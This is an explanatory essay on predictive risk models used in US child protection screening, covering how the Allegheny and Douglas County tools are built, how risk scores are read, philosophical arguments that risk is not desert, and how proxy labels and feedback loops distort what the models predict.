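# Delegating moral judgements about children and families to automated systems

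## How automated systems come to judge children and families

Each year, child protection agencies in the United States decide how to respond to millions of reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Since 2016, some agencies have given their staff estimates from predictive risk models to use in these decisions. These statistical models use past records to estimate how likely a later event is, usually that the child will enter foster care. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, often a number from 1 to 20. Other software, designed for schools, recommends how to respond to something a child has done.

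Both sorts of output are close to moral judgements about whether a parent is fit to raise a child, or what a child deserves. They therefore raise the problem of value alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims and respect the values it should, including those of the people it affects. In child protection, people disagree even about the aim, since the agency, the parent and the child may want different things from the same decision.

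Accounts conflict on how widely child welfare agencies use the models. StateScoop reports in *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that only a handful of agencies have adopted them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that many counties have, including most major metropolitan areas. Federal policy favours wider use. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, which funds state child welfare work, offered $6 million for pilots (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Ten jurisdictions won roughly $600,000 each for three-year projects expected to start on 30 September, and some of them plan to use models to sort hotline calls.

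### From the hotline call to foster care

A case begins with a referral, a report to a child protection agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Suppose a teacher phones the county hotline because a seven-year-old has come to school hungry and unwashed for two weeks. Professionals made over 70 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted for a response in 2023, and police and school staff made more than half of those, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*.

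The caseworker who takes the call (here, "caseworker" includes hotline staff as well as investigators) gathers what the agency already knows and helps decide whether it will investigate. Referrals that the agency investigates are "screened in", and the rest are "screened out". In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, and the county received 15,768 of them in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Nationally, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, according to federal figures cited in Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). The post also reports that the screened-in share had fallen from 57.6 percent in 2017.

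If the caseworker screens out the teacher's call, nobody investigates. The family is still slightly worse off, because the call stays on file. Allegheny's model uses earlier reports, even unsubstantiated ones, until state rules require their deletion. That period ranges from one year and 120 days to more than five years.

If the caseworker screens the call in, an investigator with legal authority examines how the family lives. The consequences depend on the allegation. Pennsylvania separates abuse, handled under its child protective services law, from neglect, truancy and parental drug use, which come under general protective services. An abuse investigation often runs alongside police and medical inquiries and can put a parent's name on a state register of perpetrators. A general protective investigation cannot add a parent to the register, but it may end with the agency opening a case on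 the family. Our teacher's call falls under general protective services.

Most families who go through an investigation or a milder assessment have no finding made against them. Of the children who received one in fiscal 2024, agencies found 15.8 percent to be victims of maltreatment and recorded the allegation as unsubstantiated for 56.2 percent. An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false, because investigators often face conflicting accounts and children too young to talk. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports almost as well as a substantiated one did. Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025) gives an estimate that 37.4 percent of all American children, and 53 percent of Black children, undergo an investigation before they turn eighteen.

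The most serious step is placement, the removal of a child from home into foster care. In Pennsylvania, a judge makes that decision, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports that 167,730 children entered foster care nationwide in fiscal 2024. Neglect was a reason for 63 percent of entries, physical abuse for 13 percent and inadequate housing for 12 percent; an entry can have more than one reason. Of the children who left care, 47 percent returned to their families and 28 percent were adopted. A parent with an addiction may lose a child permanently if the court's deadline for reunification passes before they recover.

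These harms must be weighed against the harm of missing a case. When an agency wrongly screens out a referral, the child goes on living with the hunger, beatings or untreated illness that prompted the call, and some of these children die. States reported 1,773 deaths from maltreatment in 2024 and 1,979 in 2023, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). The apparent fall is weak evidence that fewer children died, because five states account for all of it and each has acknowledged changes or errors in how it counted.

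Caseworkers often made both kinds of mistake before any agency had a risk score. When researchers ran Allegheny's model on old referrals, they found that caseworkers had screened out one in four of the children the model rated highest risk. They had also screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk referrals, and only 1 percent of those led to placement within two years. These figures make up much of the argument for building such a tool. They deserve some caution, because "highest risk" is the model's own label and researchers use later placement to test whether it was right.

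### How a predictive risk model is built

Agencies had decision aids long before they had predictive models, and many still rely on structured checklists. With a checklist, a caseworker answers set questions about the present allegation, and a rule turns the answers into a recommended decision. Kentucky screens its referrals this way. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* lists common criticisms of the state's process, including that it fails to link repeated reports about the same child and fails to tell neglect from poverty. A predictive model directly addresses the first problem, but its inputs show that it may do nothing about the second.

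In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe how they built one such system for a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado. They started from 221,519 records covering the Denver area and a neighbouring county between January 2015 and September 2016. Each record paired one child with one referral, so a call about three siblings produced three records. They added to each record what the state's child welfare and public benefits systems held about the child, the parents and other people named in the call.

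Next they had to choose what to predict, and they tried four outcomes: placement within 12 or 24 months for children the agency had screened in, and a new referral within 12 or 24 months for those it had screened out. They settled on placement within 24 months, which the records capture, though Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a proxy for a wider set of harms. They also removed 41 predictors related to race, which left 460. Of these, 218 describe the household's use of public benefits and 155 its history with child welfare and juvenile justice. Only 26 concern the current referral, and these mostly count the people involved and their roles. In training, staff learned that the score would not reflect anything about the current allegations.

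The researchers then fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and kept the rest to test it. Their method, logistic regression, gives each predictor *x* a weight *b*, adds up the weighted values to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a total of −3 gives about 5 percent. Fitting the model means finding the weights that produce probabilities best matching what happened to the children in the training records. With hundreds of overlapping predictors, an unrestricted fit will also pick up chance patterns that don't recur in new data. The researchers therefore used a regularised version called the lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|. This limit makes many weights exactly zero, which removes their predictors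 from the model. A more complex method, XGBoost, predicted somewhat better in the tests, but the team kept the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

Finally, the researchers ranked the predicted probabilities and divided them into 20 equal groups, giving a score of 1 to the 5 percent of records with the lowest risk and a score of 20 to the 5 percent with the highest. The score shows only how a record ranks against the others. A child who scores 20 is not twice as likely to enter foster care as one who scores 10, and the probability cannot be worked out from the score alone. The team set the cut-offs using data from the whole Denver area, and because Douglas County's families are mostly at lower risk than their neighbours, its children receive more of the low scores. When a referral names several children, it receives the highest score among them.

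### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Douglas model descends from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County introduced in August 2016 and describes as the first of its kind in child welfare. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that developed it, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) lists both researchers as investigators on that county's 2021 model. Much of what is known about these tools in practice therefore concerns designs by one small group of researchers.

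The county can draw on an unusually rich data warehouse. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's second version, which went live at the end of 2018 and uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. The first version also used welfare benefit records, but the developers dropped them because the data had changed and no longer matched the training data. The lasso selected 126 of 451 candidate variables. Unlike the Douglas model, the new version considers the kind of maltreatment the caller alleges. It predicts only placement within two years of the referral, whereas the first version showed staff the higher of two predictions, one for placement and one for a new referral.

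The tool plays no part in deciding whether to investigate alleged abuse, because state law already requires an investigation. It applies to general protective referrals such as the teacher's call, where the allegations are vaguest and caseworkers have the most discretion. These made up about 82 percent of the county's referrals in the period from late 2019 that *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) covers.

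For most referrals the caseworker sees the score on a coloured bar running from green to red and decides freely. The county sets a default for the highest and lowest scores. If the highest score on a referral is above 17 and any child on it is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk label instead of the number, and the referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default and records the reason. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen shows a recommendation not to investigate. In the 2019 design the high-risk rule covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk rule 4 percent. By design, only 15 percent of scored children receive scores of 18 to 20. The high-risk rule presumably covers a larger share of referrals because one high-scoring child is enough to bring the whole household under it. At 24 percent, about 2,800 of the 11,751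 general protective referrals in 2017 would have had investigation as the default.

Douglas County gives the score less influence. A team of caseworkers discusses the referral and reaches a decision before seeing the score, no score makes any response mandatory, and investigators never see it.

The AFST appears to remain in use, since Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes in the present tense how staff use the score alongside their own expertise. The county's publications differ on what the score predicts. That one calls it an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says it predicts future involvement in child welfare, and Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says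 it predicts foster care placement. Only the last description matches the outcome on which developers trained the second version, and foster care placement is not the same as harm.

### How to read a score

Caseworkers in Douglas County see the score alongside the predicted rate of placement at that score, so the county is a useful example for understanding what such scores mean. Eiermann and colleagues report the rates at the time of their study.

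| Score | Chance of placement within 24 months | Of 100 such children, expected in placement | Expected not in placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | under 5 percent | fewer than 5 | more than 95 |
| 20 | 35 percent | about 35 | about 65 |

Children with the model's highest score are at far higher risk of entering foster care than most children. But about 65 in 100 of them will not enter foster care in the next two years, so predicting that a particular child will enter care would be wrong more often than right.

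If the agency flags a score of 20, each of those 65 is a false positive, a case flagged as high risk where the predicted event does not follow. A false negative is a case that is not flagged where the event does follow. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the agency flags every score from 17 up, it catches more of the children who will enter foster care but also flags many more who will not.

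Low scores produce some false negatives too, and a small rate can add up across a large group. If 100 children received each score, the 800 who scored below 9 could include up to 40 who were later placed in foster care, more than the 35 among the 100 who scored 20. The true number is probably much lower, because the risk at the lowest score is very small. In a review of old referrals, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 0.3 percent of the Douglas children who scored 1 and whom the agency had screened in entered foster care within two years.

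Caseworkers missed some cases that the model would have flagged had it been running. In the same review, they had screened out over 40 percent of the children who scored 20, and 27 percent of those screened out were later referred again and entered foster care.

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates. Among children given a 35 percent chance of entering foster care, for example, about 35 in 100 do. Developers usually check calibration separately for each demographic group, and the Douglas team reported that Black and Hispanic children entered foster care at much the same rate as other children with the same score. A well-calibrated tool can still produce all 65 false positives, because calibration doesn't show which of the children with a given score will enter care.

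Developers also report how well a model ranks cases, usually as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The second version of the AFST reached 76 percent, which is useful for sorting a queue of cases but still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

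### Scoring a family and judging a child

A family risk model uses a household's past to estimate a probability. A caseworker then decides how to respond, or a county default applies. A system that judges a child's own behaviour starts from an incident, such as a teacher's account of a fight, and produces an evaluation or a consequence, such as a warning or a suspension. The risk model's forecast can be checked two years later against whether the child entered foster care, but no later event settles whether a nine-year-old deserved to miss a school trip.

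In practice, judgements about children and parents overlap, because a child's conduct can become part of the evidence an agency uses to decide whether to investigate the parents. In Pennsylvania, truancy can start a general protective referral and so produce a score for the household. The AFST draws on juvenile probation records. Douglas County's screening has a separate route for "youth in crisis", but supervisors handling those referrals also receive the score. Nationally, the child's behaviour was a recorded reason for 8 percent of entries into foster care in fiscal 2024.

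## The philosophical argument: risk is not desert

The claim that the nine-year-old deserved to miss the school trip has three parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is a way of treating that person, and B is the fact that makes the treatment right. Philosophers call B the desert base. Here S is the child, M is missing the trip, and B might be that the child hit a classmate.

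Much of the later debate starts from Joel Feinberg's essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963). In a passage that Grant Babcock quotes on Libertarianism.org, Feinberg held that people deserve things because of "some possessed characteristic or prior activity". He distinguished desert from entitlement, which comes from rules. The runner who crosses the line first is entitled to the trophy, even if a faster runner who got injured halfway deserved it more. Allegheny County's default for high scores is a rule of this kind, and the fact that a referral meets it doesn't show what the parents deserve.

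Feinberg also thought that desert is always a reason for treating someone a certain way but not always a conclusive one. A school could agree that the child deserved to miss the trip and still decide to take them.

### What a forecast lacks

Some facts cannot be desert bases. It may be true of an innocent man that punishing him would calm a riot, but hardly anyone thinks he deserves punishment for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* collects principles that philosophers have proposed for which facts qualify. According to these principles, the base must be a fact about the person, the person must be responsible for it, and it must already hold when the person begins to deserve the treatment.

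A score of 20 in Douglas County falls short on all of these. Its 35 percent chance of placement describes what happened to other families with similar records. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) sets out the inference: this person has feature G, a share x of the other people with G had feature F, so we should be about x confident that this person has F.

A parent may be responsible for some of the entries behind a score, such as a recent jail term, but not for others, such as a neighbour's mistaken report. The model adds them into one total, so nobody can tell from the score which kind raised it.

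The predicted placement also lies in the future, and most children who score 20 will not be placed. One argument holds that even punishment in advance could be deserved, because a person who is going to commit a crime already has the property of being about to commit it, but this applies only if the crime will happen. A judge also decides whether to place a child, so even a perfect forecast of placement would predict what a court will do.

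A judgement about what someone deserves also identifies a fitting response. On Feinberg's view, people basically deserve attitudes such as approval or disapproval, which grades, prizes and penalties express. A risk score gives no grounds for either attitude. A 35 percent chance that a child will be placed in care is as compatible with giving the family a food parcel as with removing the child.

The responsibility principle is the most contested of the three. A child who falls ill deserves care and sympathy without having done anything to earn them, and diners made sick by a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation. But these are benefits, and some philosophers hold that deserving a harm takes more responsibility than deserving a benefit. If they are right, a child who lashes out after a terrible year may deserve a lot of help and very little punishment.

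### Children and parents as hard cases

Children are only partly responsible for what they do, and they become more responsible as they grow. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating someone as an individual. On this account, we must see people's past decisions as their own and recognise that they can reflect on their impulses and manage them in future. A fifteen-year-old who plans an attack on a classmate meets both conditions fairly well, while a four-year-old who bites barely meets either. Whether a nine-year-old meets them depends on the child and the day, and a teacher's two-line report of a fight leaves most of that out. People who ask a language model to choose the punishment usually give it no more than such a report.

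Adults have also chosen nearly everything about the nine-year-old's circumstances, including the school, the street and the people at home. Jorgensen notes a dilemma in criminal law about adults who grew up in concentrated urban poverty and never had a comparable chance to avoid crime. The problem is worse for a child, because the child still lives there and cannot leave.

We ordinarily hold parents, as adults, responsible for how they treat their children. But agencies may record poverty as neglect. A child might come to school hungry because the mother spent the money on drink or because her benefit payment was late, and an entry reading "inadequate food" would cover both. Poverty can also enter a model directly, for example through the Douglas team's many predictors about public benefits.

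Feinberg argued that a refuse collector who has the job through bad luck or a lack of skill or opportunity deserves extra pay to make up for it. By the same reasoning, if a mother is poor through no fault of her own, that is a reason to help her. A model that raises her risk score because she claims benefits may be using a reason to help her as a warning sign. This could still improve the forecast, and would be a mistake only if someone read the higher score as a criticism of her.

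### How a forecast comes to work as a verdict

Suppose the mother of the hungry seven-year-old spent two years in foster care as a girl. Agencies often have records of a parent's time in care. In *Protecting Children, Preserving Families*, Scherz (2011) describes six months of observation in a California child protection department, where the thick files that investigators received with a new case often included the parents' childhood histories.

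Suppose a predictive model gives a mother's time in foster care as a child a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure), and that her family's total would otherwise be −3. The total becomes −2.3, and the probability of placement rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent. She did nothing to cause the increase, and if the county removed her from home because her father beat her, the increase results from abuse she suffered.

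The system then converts the probability into a rank, and in Allegheny County a family with a high enough rank gets a high-risk label. That label sounds like a description of the mother, whereas "about 35 in 100 families like this one" is plainly a statement about a group.

Next an investigator comes to the door, looks in the kitchen and talks to the child without the mother present. People are mostly treated this way when someone thinks they have done wrong, and Feinberg's account helps explain why it hurts. If the point of a penalty is the disapproval it expresses, someone who is treated in a way that feels like a penalty will reasonably infer disapproval, so the mother can feel blamed even if everyone at the agency is careful not to blame her.

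In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) points out that a spectator who says "the defendant is guilty" only expresses an opinion, but when jurors say it at the end of a trial, other people act on it because the institution works that way. The high-risk label has a little of this power because it triggers the county's default. The comparison is limited, since the label imposes no penalty, but a county that calls the label information leaves out part of what it does.

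### Protection without blame

A defender of these tools could accept all of this and reply that it is irrelevant, because child protection isn't meant to judge what parents deserve. The seven-year-old needs dinner tonight whether her mother is drunk or broke, and she would go hungry if the agency waited to decide whether her mother was to blame.

Much of this is hard to dispute. A child's claim to protection does not depend on anyone's guilt. If agencies could investigate only blameworthy parents, they would have to ignore a child in danger from a parent with a severe mental illness.

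The agency still owes the parent a justification. An investigation is intrusive and a removal is far worse, for the child as well as the parent. Scherz cites *Santosky v. Kramer*, in which the US Supreme Court recognised parents' "fundamental liberty interest" in the care and custody of their children. Parents still have that interest when the agency calls a measure protective.

Jorgensen sets out what such a justification must contain, although the account concerns criminal law. On this account, coercive procedures must be justifiable to each person subject to them, so benefits to the public as a whole are not enough. If the state uses a predictive factor to decide whom to burden, people must be able to control that factor deliberately and know that the state uses it. If some people bear extra burdens they cannot avoid, they must gain more from the practice than they lose.

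The mother's years in foster care clearly fail the control condition, because Jorgensen rules out predictors that people have little chance of escaping and gives an unstable family environment as an example. The condition on burdens is harder to apply. If the investigator finds an empty fridge and arranges food and a rent payment, the family may well be better off. If the investigator finds nothing, and the visit frightens a child and adds an entry to the family's file, any benefit went to children in other households, and Jorgensen does not treat gains to other people as decisive.

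Sabera thinks these conditions are too weak, because things that look controllable often aren't. Someone from a poor, heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to have friends with arrest records, and a rule that assumes people can choose their friends ignores this. Sabera holds that punishment must be based on what a person has done, so no prediction can justify it, however fair the predictors. Sabera accepts detention to prevent a grave crime only in rare cases, based on the suspect's own highly suspicious acts.

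Neither argument fully applies to child protection. In criminal law, the person who bears the burden is the one whose conduct is at issue. Child protection also involves a child, who has no more control over the household than the mother had over the one she grew up in. A strict ban on predictors outside a parent's control could remove a warning that would have saved that child. The arguments still seem to support a narrower requirement that the agency's reason for acting, even if it is about future harm, must concern this child in this home.

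Slobogin (2021) proposes a compromise for sentencing that suggests how to do this. Under it, the range of permissible sentences depends on what the offender deserves, and parole boards use risk assessments only to choose within that range. In child protection, evidence about the current allegation could determine the range of permissible responses, and a risk score could then help decide how soon someone visits. Allegheny's default goes further, because a high score can lead to an investigation when the allegation alone might not have.

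### Group statistics and the single case

Suppose the agency accepts that it owes the mother a reason. There is an old dispute over whether "families with records like yours often end up in court" can be that reason. In one of Thomson's examples, Mrs Smith is driving home late when a weaving cab forces her into a parked car. She cannot see the cab's colour, but Red Cab operates six in ten of the cabs in town that night. So the probability that a Red Cab driver caused the crash is 60 percent, and a civil claim need only be more probable than not. Most people are still uneasy about making Red Cab pay. In another example, Tice and a second attacker shoot at a man. Tice fires 95 of the 100 pellets, and a single pellet from one of the two guns kills the man. Thomson expects people to be at least as uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

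Thomson suggests that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks the right causal connection to the alleged fact. A witness to whom the cab looked red would supply that connection, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would news of a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening, because the party would explain the crash. Without such evidence, a jury that correctly finds against Red Cab is right only by luck. Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, but argues that they provide something other than a higher probability.

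The teacher's report is the kind of evidence Thomson wants, since a lack of food at home would explain why the child is hungry at school. A long record of benefit claims is closer to the count of cabs. The mother's time in foster care could be either. Thomson allows that statistics can count as individualised evidence when they support a causal explanation of the case. For example, a firm's racially lopsided workforce may suggest that it intends to discriminate and so rejected a particular applicant because of race. If the mother's childhood left her unable to cope, and that is why her daughter is hungry, her history is part of the explanation. Someone would have to talk to her to establish this, because the lasso selects variables that improve prediction, whether or not they cause anything.

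Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is more accepting of statistical evidence. According to Lever's summary in *Statistical Discrimination* (2016), he sees nothing obviously wrong with relying on it when finer-grained evidence is unavailable or too hard to get. When the practice is wrong, it is because of something else about the treatment or the reasons for it. Police stops based on racial profiling, for instance, put heavy burdens on already disadvantaged groups. Lever objects that this view takes statistics too much for granted, since people have to construct them from sources that may not suit the purpose, and many who use them do not understand them well.

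In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, published in the same journal issue as Thomson's argument, Schmalbeck called the argument unconvincing but admitted to being far from sure that it was wrong. Courts do not follow it consistently either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points to toxic exposure lawsuits, in which courts treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient for liability.

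For child protection, the more useful part of Thomson's paper may be her discussion of the consequences of error. She compares the loss from acting on a claim that turns out false with the loss from failing to act on one that turns out true. The more the first exceeds the second, the surer we must be that our evidence guarantees the claim. Criminal courts set a high standard because society thinks it much worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. At the hotline, failing to act is often the worse error. A needless visit is bad, but a child can die if a case is missed. When an agency considers removing a child, either mistake can be terrible. Thomson does not discuss child protection, but by her reasoning, much weaker evidence would justify a visit than a removal.

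Jorgensen reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a belief should be resilient, meaning that it holds up against new information, before anyone relies on it to harm a person. A belief based on a score of 20 has very little resilience, because seeing a well-stocked kitchen could change it. A score is therefore a decent reason to investigate, but a poor reason to take any action that an investigation might show to be wrong.

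### The value judgement in the threshold

Someone still has to decide how much risk is enough. Let p be the probability that a child will come to harm without an investigation, L the badness of missing such a case and W the badness of a needless investigation. If an investigation would prevent the harm, and nothing else matters, the agency should investigate when

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + L).

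If missing a case is nine times as bad as investigating needlessly, the threshold is 10 percent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 percent. A model can estimate p, or at least the probability of a recorded proxy, but no amount of data will supply the ratio of L to W.

Scherz argues that risk tools help agencies avoid discussing that ratio. The California staff disagreed deeply about it. One veteran caseworker thought foster care could damage children more than the abuse that brought them there, while a supervisor with over 20 years' experience thought colleagues were ignoring danger. Whether a case went to court often depended on who handled it. The department was adopting risk assessment forms in the hope of making such decisions consistent.

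At a state-mandated training day, Scherz joined 35 caseworkers to discuss the case of a three-year-old girl with injuries to her face and neck. Her father had allegedly hurt her when she tried to stop him fighting with her mother. Small groups spent two hours assessing 12 factors for immediate safety and 15 for the level of services. They had no instructions for combining the factors and no set level of risk that called for removal. Scherz's group tentatively agreed that the girl could avoid foster care if she and her mother went to a shelter or the father moved out. The instructor then announced that the correct answer was removal. When a newly hired caseworker objected that removal would itself be traumatic, the instructor declined to debate the point and gave her a pencil with a pink feather for "good thinking".

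Scherz draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that science can identify the means to an end but cannot choose between ends. A form that lists risk factors makes the decision look technical, but it doesn't settle the choice between protecting children and keeping families together. The evidence comes from one county in 2005 and 2006, and the training form was cruder than the county's own, which added up 23 yes-or-no answers to reach a risk level. Even so, a caseworker who knows that a family is at "very high" risk may still not know whether that risk is high enough to justify separating the family.

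Only part of this criticism applies to Allegheny's tool, because the county has published a threshold for investigation that anyone can dispute. But that threshold is only a rank, so a resident who wanted to dispute it would still need to know what chance of harm the county is prepared to leave uninvestigated.

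## What the models predict, and how their decisions return as data

Nobody can work out a child's chance of being harmed from the county's records, because no agency knows about every child who was harmed. If a model predicts placement outside the home instead, its score reflects the agency's own past decisions. Once the score influences new decisions, those decisions can end up in the data for the next model.

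### Placement in place of harm

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the thing a decision-maker cares about and Y for the recorded event that a model predicts in its place. Y is a proxy label. One of their examples is a health model that predicts the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. In child protection, Y* is harm to the child and Y is usually placement. The chance of placement has several parts:

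P(placement) = P(harm) × P(placement, given harm) + P(no harm) × P(placement, given no harm)

P(harm) depends on the child's situation, but the chances of placement for harmed and unharmed children depend on what the agency and the court do. Suppose that children in two neighbourhoods each face a 20 percent chance of serious harm, and that no unharmed child ever enters care. In the first neighbourhood, the court removes half of the harmed children, so the chance of placement is 10 percent. In the second, the court removes only a quarter because a family centre takes on many of the same cases, so the chance is 5 percent. A model that reported those figures would be right about placement, but a caseworker who read them as the risk of harm would wrongly think the first neighbourhood was twice as dangerous as the second.

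Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the AFST may be predicting the child welfare system's response instead of the underlying risk. To test this, they compared the second version's scores with records from the hospital that most children in the county use. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and for injuries that suggest abuse they were 1.46 times as high. So the score tracks something outside the agency's decisions, but less well for Black children, for whom the odds ratio for injuries that suggest abuse was 1.23, compared with 1.60 for other children.

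The team also used cancer as a placebo test, since a score that picks out abuse should be unrelated to cancer. They found no strong link overall, but among non-Black children the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral, a larger ratio than for abusive injury in the same children. The cancer estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval 1.16 to 2.43), but it suggests that part of the link with injuries may reflect general ill health or how often a family goes to hospital. Hospital injury records are also a poor check on neglect, because a child who comes to school hungry may never appear in them.

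### Risk under past practice and risk without an investigation

A second problem is that earlier decisions can change the outcome itself. Let X be everything the agency's records hold about a child when the call comes in. Let T be 1 if the agency screens the referral in and 0 if it screens it out, and let Y be 1 if some later event happens, such as another referral within six months. Each child has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the agency investigates and Y(0) if it does not, but only one of them happens.

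A model fitted to all past records estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome among past children with records like X. Since Y is always 0 or 1, this average is a probability. It mixes the results of two different decisions:

E[Y|X] = P(T=1|X) × E[Y|X, T=1] + P(T=0|X) × E[Y|X, T=0]

A hotline caseworker who is deciding whether to send anyone needs E[Y(0)|X], the chance of the event if nobody goes.

The recorded rate at which families return to the hotline can differ a lot from the rate if nobody visited them. In a hypothetical group of 100 families with a new baby and an addicted parent, 40 would come back within six months if nobody visited, but only 10 would if someone did, because treatment works. Caseworkers know this and have always screened in 80 percent of such families, so the recorded rate is 0.8 × 10 percent + 0.2 × 40 percent, or 16 percent. In a second group of 100 families, all in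 custody disputes, 20 come back whatever the agency does. A model fitted to the records ranks the custody disputes above the families with babies. If caseworkers followed it, they would stop visiting the families whom visits had helped.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, derive the right quantity in two steps:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0]

The first step assumes conditional ignorability, which means that among children with the same X, those the agency screened in would on average have fared the same without an investigation as those it screened out. The second step assumes consistency, meaning that a child's recorded outcome is the outcome under the decision the agency actually made, so Y equals Y(0) whenever T is 0. The derivation also requires overlap, P(T=0|X) > 0. For every kind of record the model will score, the agency must have screened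 out some children, or there would be no outcomes to average.

Developers can follow the formula by fitting the model only on children whom the agency screened out. Language models often omit this step when asked to write such a model.

Ignorability is the assumption most open to doubt, and it cannot be tested with the records. Caseworkers hear things on the phone that never reach the database. If they screen out calls that sound minor, the screened-out children are safer than screened-in children with identical records, and the model will underestimate the risk of leaving a family alone.

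Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, think the assumption may be reasonable for Allegheny County, where the data include the type of allegation and caseworkers' ratings of risk and danger. They used more than 30,000 hotline calls to build two models that predict re-referral within six months, one from all the calls and one from only those screened out. When they compared the predictions with the recorded outcomes, the model built from all the calls looked better, and the other seemed to overestimate risk.

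That comparison has the same flaw as the first model, because many of the recorded outcomes followed an investigation. So the researchers estimated what would have happened on each call without one:

estimate = s(X) + [(1 − T) / P(T=0|X)] × (Y − s(X))

Here s(X) is the prediction of the model built from screened-out calls. For a screened-in call, T is 1, so the second term is zero and the formula gives the prediction unchanged. For a screened-out call, the formula adds the model's actual error, scaled up to represent similar calls that the agency screened in. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the estimated screening probabilities are right. By this measure, the model built from screened-out calls was well calibrated, while the model built from all the calls underestimated risk.

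The method still relies on ignorability, so Coston and colleagues also looked at the children who later entered foster care, presumably among those in most danger. If the county had used the model built from all the calls to choose which calls to screen in, while still screening in about half, it would have screened out nearly half of these children. The other model would have screened in 73 percent of them. The model built from all the calls had an AUC of 48 percent when ranking investigated children by whether they entered care, slightly worse than guessing, while the other model had an AUC of 62 percent. This check depends on the judgement of caseworkers and courts, but it is hard to explain why a risk model would do worse than chance at finding the children in most danger unless investigations had lowered the recorded risk of the families who most needed them.

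The deployed AFST differs because Vaithianathan and colleagues trained its second version only on screened-in records, 45,801 out of 82,211. It therefore estimates something close to E[Y|X, T=1], the chance of placement if the agency investigates. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't predict what will happen if nobody investigates. The model will also give low scores to families whom investigators reliably helped to stay together.

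The developers could not simply have trained the model on screened-out children instead. Coston and colleagues point out that the county observes placement only for cases under investigation, so placement data cannot show the risk without an investigation. Re-referral can be observed for any child, investigated or not. But the AFST's developers dropped it as an outcome after the first version, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes with many calls about the same issue, and partly because referral is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Agencies must therefore choose between placement, which is closer to serious harm but observed only where they investigated, and re-referral, which can be observed for every child but is a poor measure of harm.

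### A feedback loop in numbers

A hypothetical agency serves two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 children, of whom 50 are harmed every year. The agency can investigate 900 children a year. It picks them at random within each group, and its investigations always uncover any harm that has occurred. Last year it happened to investigate 600 children in A and 300 in B, so it found 30 harmed children in A and 15 in B. A model fitted to these findings, with uninvestigated children counted as unharmed, estimates the risk at 3 percent in A and 1.5 percent in B, although the true risk is 5 percent in both.

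If the agency divides its investigations in proportion to predicted risk, A gets 600 again and B gets 300. The agency finds 30 and 15 harmed children, and retraining produces the same model. The false 2:1 ratio can last forever, as could any other ratio the agency started with.

The result is worse if the agency always investigates the higher-scored group first. All 900 investigations go to A, and within a year the findings include nothing from B. A more cautious agency that moved 100 investigations a year towards the higher-scored group would reach the same result in three years.

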